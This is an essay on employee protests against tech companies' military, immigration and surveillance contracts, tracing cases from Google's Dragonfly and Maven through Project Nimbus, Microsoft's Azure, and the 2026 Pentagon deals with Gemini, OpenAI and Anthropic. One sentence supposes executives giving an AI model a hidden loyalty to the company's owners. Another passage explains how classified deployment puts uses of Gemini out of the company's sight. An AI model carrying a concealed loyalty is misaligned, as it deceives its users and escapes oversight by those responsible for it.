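Google took months to say clearly that Dragonfly was over. The Intercept (2019) reported that a group of employees monitoring the code found about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February, though these may have come from engineers finishing old tasks. About 100 people were still assigned to Dragonfly's budget. Six more employees had left since December, partly over Dragonfly and how management had handled it. In March, Google told reporters that no work was under way. On 16 July 2019, Karan Bhatia,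 a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to a transcript from Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). He did not rule out other products for China, but Google has not brought its search engine back there.

### Microsoft's immigration and Army contracts

Microsoft employees were campaigning at the same time, but management kept both contracts they opposed. The first was a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants. In June 2018, while the Trump administration was separating children from their parents at the Mexican border, employees wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella demanding that he cancel the contract and adopt a policy against working with any client that violates international human rights law.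 More than 100 people signed within hours, according to The Washington Times (2018).

Nadella replied the same day in a memo to all staff, which Axios' *Under fire, Microsoft CEO calls child separation policy "abhorrent"* (2018) reproduces in full. He called the policy "cruel and abusive" but said that Microsoft supplied ICE only with email, calendars, messaging and document management. He did not offer to end the contract. President Trump ordered an end to the separations the next day, which removed the most urgent reason for the protest. Employees later gave Nadella a petition with more than 300,000 signatures, most of which must have come from outside the company, but he did not change his position.

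The contract was worth about 92 minutes of Microsoft's revenue, not much more than Maven was worth to Google. A contract's small size therefore does not guarantee that management will give way. Microsoft had sold software to government agencies for decades, and cancelling one contract over a policy dispute could have worried all of them.

In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. The Army wanted soldiers to use it in training and combat, and one stated aim was to "increase lethality". *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that more than 50 employees signed a letter of protest on 22 February 2019. According to Auganix's *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract* (2019), they asked Microsoft to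 cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an outside ethics board with the power to enforce that policy. The signatories thought the contract showed how weak Microsoft's existing AI ethics review was.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had set out the company's position in a blog post the previous October. He wrote that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, including Microsoft's, and that a company that left the market would lose influence over how the military used AI. Employees who did not want to work on a project could ask to move to another.

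The offer to let objectors move to other work made refusal safer for them but did little to limit management, because the company would move them off the project and keep a team willing to do the work. The HoloLens protesters also pointed out that employees can ask to move only if they know how the company will use their work. Some of them had built HoloLens for architects and surgeons, long before the Army became a customer.

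Neither protest ended the work. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reported that Microsoft employees were circulating another letter in October 2019, this time against a contract between ICE and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary. GitHub refused to cancel the contract. Microsoft was still supplying ICE in February 2026, when the Guardian reported that the agency had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft answered that it did not think ICE was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians (Reuters, *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech*, 2026).

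The Army expanded the headset programme in 2021 with a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers who tested the headset complained of headaches and nausea, and Congress held back money. In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take over development and production, with Microsoft supplying cloud computing. This gave the Army a supplier that was founded to make military technology and whose employees had joined to build weapons. Six years after their protest, the protesters got part of what they had asked for because the product had struggled.

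### The objection from democratic legitimacy

Three days after the HoloLens letter, Nadella told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". An elected government decides how to defend the country and answers to courts, legislators and voters. Nobody elected Microsoft's executives or engineers, so if they refuse to supply the army because they dislike its policies, they put their own judgement in place of the public's.

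A few dozen people with rare skills could hold views that most voters reject, and voters could not remove them. The employees who opposed Maven did not have to answer for any harm a delay might have caused.

The employees answered that they were deciding what they themselves would build. "We did not sign up to develop weapons," they wrote in the letter Axios (2019) published, and they demanded a say in how Microsoft used their work. An election authorizes a government to buy headsets but does not oblige any particular engineer to make them. The signatories also described themselves as a global coalition. Many Microsoft employees live outside the United States and have no vote there, so they could hardly have delegated the decision to the US government.

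Microsoft did not follow its principle consistently either. In April 2019 Smith said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force because the software might lead officers to stop women and people from minorities too often. The police also answered to an elected government, so Microsoft evidently believed that a company could sometimes refuse such a customer. The only remaining question is who in the company should decide.

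The objection that staff are overruling voters is strongest when their company is the only possible supplier, because the government can't turn to a competitor and a refusal becomes a veto over public policy. Refusals are also most effective in this case, because staff have the most leverage over a sole supplier.

Nadella's argument does not apply to company leaders who misuse AI for themselves. Voters have not authorised chief executives to give a model a hidden loyalty to the company's owners or to spy on the owners' opponents. Employees who refuse to help with that are protecting elected institutions from private power, so anyone who accepts the argument should want them to refuse. Nor would it have justified Dragonfly, because the Chinese government that wanted the censorship was unelected.

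It is harder to judge a leader who works with an elected official to get around the courts or the legislature. Nadella spoke of elected institutions, and an official who evades their limits cannot claim their authority. But engineers would need to know this was happening, and a leader could describe the project as secret national security work. Staff who had learned to defer to the government might then ask no further questions.

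### Google's rules and dismissals in 2019

While Dragonfly was still running, Google had begun to restrict what its staff could find out. In August 2018 managers cut off access to documents about the project and stopped remote employees from watching staff meetings on their own computers. In September the human resources department ordered employees to delete the engineer's memo about what the app would record. The department's emails contained trackers that showed when recipients had read them.

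Google went further in August 2019, when it published guidelines telling employees to spend their working time on their jobs instead of debating politics. In November it cut its weekly staff meeting to once a month and limited it to business matters, so employees lost the weekly opportunity to question executives that the Maven organisers had used.

On 25 November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. It accused them of repeatedly searching for and sharing information they did not need for their work. They said Google was punishing them for organising, which in Rivers's case included a petition against working for US Customs and Border Protection. Google may have had a genuine security concern, but employees had relied on searching internal systems to check what executives told them about Dragonfly. In December Google dismissed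 a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers. Google had hired a consultancy known for opposing unions, and Spiers had written a browser notice that reminded colleagues of their right to organise whenever they visited the consultancy's website.

The dismissed employees took their cases to the National Labor Relations Board. In December 2020 the board's lawyers issued a complaint, a formal accusation for a judge to hear, alleging that Google had illegally monitored employees and illegally dismissed Berland and Spiers. The lawyers took up the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman only in May 2021, eighteen months after their dismissal, when they changed their position on protests over the border agency.

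## Israeli and Pentagon contracts at Microsoft and Google, 2021–2026

In May 2021, Google signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, while employees it had dismissed in 2019 were still pursuing their complaints. Under the contract, Google and Amazon build data centres in Israel and supply cloud computing to public bodies there. Nimbus would be much harder for Google to leave than Maven. The two companies agreed not to shut down their services or deny them to particular government entities, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

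### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in October 2025 that the contract also barred Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke the companies' own rules. The companies had reportedly agreed to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court made them hand over its data, by paying the Israeli government a small sum that matched the dialling code of the court's country. Both companies denied evading the law.

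Employees who opposed Nimbus were asking Google to break a contract, whereas those who opposed Maven had only needed it to let one lapse. Google says the Nimbus work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. But Breese points to training materials leaked in 2022, which showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

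The staff campaign began in October 2021, when more than 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees anonymously published a letter in the Guardian. In March 2024 Google fired Eddie Hatfield, a cloud engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's New York office and in the California office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all.

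No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins, said some of the 50 had only been watching. Google said each had been personally involved in disrupting work. Pichai told staff the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". About a dozen people had resigned over Maven; roughly four times as many lost their jobs over Nimbus, and Google kept the Nimbus contract.

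Employees who occupied an executive's office gave Google a reason to dismiss them that a petition would not have. But petitions were no more effective. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking management to review military customers' use of the lab's technology and to set up a new body to govern it. Months later Google had taken no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

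### What Microsoft cut off in 2025

Microsoft employees had more success, though only after a leak. Their campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, was named after Microsoft's cloud service, whose customers include the Israeli military. In October 2024 Microsoft dismissed two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Others lost their jobs in spring 2025 after interrupting speeches by executives. In May 2025 Microsoft said reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

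On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from both the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Protesters then set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four more employees.

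On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The investigation had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The surveillance therefore probably continued after the decision ended Microsoft's part in it.

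The press evidence explains most of Microsoft's change of position. Staff had campaigned for more than a year without changing it, and the company moved seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Smith publicly credited the newspaper, whose sources had told him something that Microsoft's own reviews had missed. Employees still mattered, because some of those sources worked at Microsoft and protests on campus made it harder for the company to wait for attention to fade. The leakers seem to have achieved more than the people who occupied the office, with fewer personal consequences.

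Microsoft could also act because it had kept the right to enforce its terms of service. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, Google had given up that right, and its management, faced with the same revelation, could only have done nothing or broken the contract.

### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the promises in its AI Principles not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. It would instead weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned in 2026, says that cannot be true. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he objects that a principle has to bind a company before the company knows what it would gain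 by breaking it.

The change also meant that employees could no longer object that a project broke a published rule, as they could in 2018. After February 2025 they had to argue that a project's harms outweighed its benefits, and management decided whether they did.

Google's internal reviewers could still stop some projects. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice, and that its proposal was among the successful ones. On 11 February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google told the government that it was withdrawing and gave "resourcing" as the official reason. Google showed restraint here, although nobody has reported a staff protest over the contest. The reviewers' job was also easy in one respect, because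 they knew exactly what the Pentagon wanted to build.

### The classified Gemini agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused in February. Google was negotiating over its own models, Gemini. On 27 April about 600 Google employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and create a permanent ethics board that included employees. More than 18 senior staff signed the letter, including vice presidents.

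Google signed the agreement within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military, Beatrice Nolan reports.

Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful government purpose, which can include planning missions and choosing targets. The agreement includes wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording is not legally enforceable against the Pentagon. Google cannot veto particular uses, and if Gemini's safety filters block a lawful government use, Google must adjust them on request.

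Limiting use to "lawful" purposes also rules out less than it seems to. American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers, and an AI system could assemble it into detailed profiles of millions of citizens. Congress wrote most surveillance law before that was practical.

The classified setting weakens the staff check further. Google's engineers can't see what happens on a secret military network, and Turner suspects that Google just delivers servers with no connection back to the company. If an official used Gemini to profile dissidents, the only witnesses would be people working for the government. Google's employees probably wouldn't know about it, so they couldn't refuse or leak.

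Google generally responds to critics by saying that it reviews its contracts and protects employees who raise concerns. The drone contest supports the claim that it reviews contracts. But the reviewers rejected the drone project because they knew its purpose, and they cannot reject uses they never hear about.

### Turner's attempt to recruit one executive

Turner had spent about three months trying to prevent the agreement. He began in January 2026, after federal agents shot dead two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to immigration agencies. He thought that sit-ins, petitions and even the resignation of 100 ordinary engineers would not move Pichai, but that one of the few people who were very hard to replace might. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

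Turner worried that if several senior employees threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses of $15 million, and the rest would lose confidence in each other. He still collected about 250 signatures on a private petition so that Dean would know he had support. He found signatories partly by noting who had put a heart on his posts in an internal discussion channel.

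In March, Dean and 18 people from DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief reminded some officials of the Maven protest and added to their doubts about relying on Google, so the protest was still reducing the Pentagon's trust in the company eight years later. That distrust may also have given Google a reason to accept unusually permissive terms, because it had to convince a customer that expected it to back out, but there is no direct evidence of this.

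Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days, and Google Cloud would hold two of its seven seats. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would show that he had. Turner took the proposal to lunch with Dean and later sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment. Meanwhile, managers had assured him that Google would not sign an "any lawful use" deal.

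Because Google obtained no binding limits, Turner infers that Dean probably never threatened to resign. Turner is an interested witness and declines to describe the lunch. He accepts that the Pentagon might have refused any limits. In that case, a threat from Dean could have succeeded only by stopping the deal.

Dean left Google in August. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive the same day and became its chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Dean resigned three months after the agreement was signed, too late to prevent it.

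### The DeepMind union

On 5 May, other DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 people. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reports that 98 per cent had voted in favour. Only CWU members took part in that vote, and Fortune (2026) notes that DeepMind's employees in general had not voted.

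The organisers wanted Google to restore its ban on weapons and mass surveillance, accept independent ethics oversight and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. If talks failed, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on core products such as Gemini (JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*). Unlike a petition, such a strike would withhold work Google badly needs, but none has taken place.

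Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 20 May 2026). In November, after a change in the law, it also agreed to let recruiters from a different union, Prospect, into its British offices (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

At the start of December DeepMind's London staff, by then about 1,200 people, were expecting a formal vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the union will win if more people vote for it than against. Management argues that even then it would have to negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays. Management's legal case is strong, because British law requires an employer to discuss only those three subjects with a union it has been made to recognise,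 unless the two sides agree on more. The right to refuse a project may be the most realistic of the demands, since it concerns employees' own working conditions and leaves Google free to choose its customers, though Google could still give the project to someone else.

### Resignations over the Pentagon agreement

Few people have publicly left over the agreement. When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android phones. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported his resignation in June. Mayrhofer said he would serve his notice until August but immediately stop any work on AI that the agreement might cover. According to AskFuzz, he added that he could afford to leave because he had a tenured university post, whereas many colleagues depended on their salaries.

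Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids, stopped working the day after the agreement became public. She used sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had earlier posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, and says moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide".

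Liguori won one concession. Her contract forbade her ever to disparage Google, and she publicly broke that clause. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce it against former employees who criticised the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reports that Google had already changed its contracts for new recruits, while researchers were still pressing it to amend the old ones. Steinhorn writes that by December Google was considering amending them. The change makes it safer to speak out, but the Pentagon agreement remains in place, and Google has given no public sign that it will withdraw from it.

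### Why the protest of 2026 achieved less

Support was lower than in 2018, when about 5 per cent of Google's staff signed the Maven letter. The 1,000 people who signed in 2026 were roughly half of one per cent of a workforce that had more than doubled. Some employees had no chance to sign because they had not heard about the agreement. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about it because Google had never clearly announced it, and Turner learned of it late at night from a chat group outside the company. Since Maven, Google had closed many of the internal forums where such news used to spread.

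Timing also worked against the protesters in 2026. Google signed on the day their letter appeared, whereas in 2018 protesters had two months of bad publicity and an approaching renewal date as leverage.

Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames much of the decline on layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hopes that AI may replace engineers. This is plausible for Google as a whole, which cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. It fits DeepMind less well, since Steinhorn reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing people. Its researchers still had leverage, but very few threatened to use it.

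Fear probably explains part of that. Google employees knew that 50 people had been dismissed over Nimbus, and the union's organisers still speak to reporters anonymously. High pay may deter people just as much, because a researcher with valuable unvested shares has more to lose by resigning than by signing a letter.

Google could also point out that OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Microsoft and Amazon had been willing to do Maven's work too, so this was not entirely new. The larger change was in what the government might do to a company that refused. By April Google had seen the Pentagon try to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains, and it had antitrust cases to worry about. When it left Maven in 2018, it had lost only a small contract and some goodwill.

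The nature of the work may matter more than any of these. Maven's software and the air gap were separate projects for government customers, whereas the Pentagon now wants the same Gemini models that Google sells to everyone. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for students also improves it for military planners, so employees have little separate military work to refuse. Objectors would have to stop work on Google's main AI product, so the proposed research strikes are a more serious threat than the letter but much harder to organise.

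### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's staff got further, with help from its customers. The company announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, after saying it shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI reworked parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, appeared to guarantee some protection against domestic mass surveillance, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the text. Other analysts have found wide loopholes in it.

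The boycott of OpenAI is an important difference between its case and Google's. OpenAI depends heavily on subscribers who can easily cancel, and they were angry at the same time as its staff. Google signed two months later, when public attention had moved on, and few people give up Google's search engine or email over a contract. Even at OpenAI, the pressure changed the wording of the agreement, but the Pentagon remained a customer.

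At Anthropic, it was the company's leaders who refused to remove contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and Turner notes that the judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

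Anthropic's leaders may have expected employees to leave if the company gave in, but no public revolt forced them to refuse, so the case is poor evidence that staff can restrain a leader who wants to go ahead. It does show how severely a government can punish a company for refusing. Google employees were asking their managers to risk the same treatment, even though the Pentagon would still have had a supplier if Google refused.
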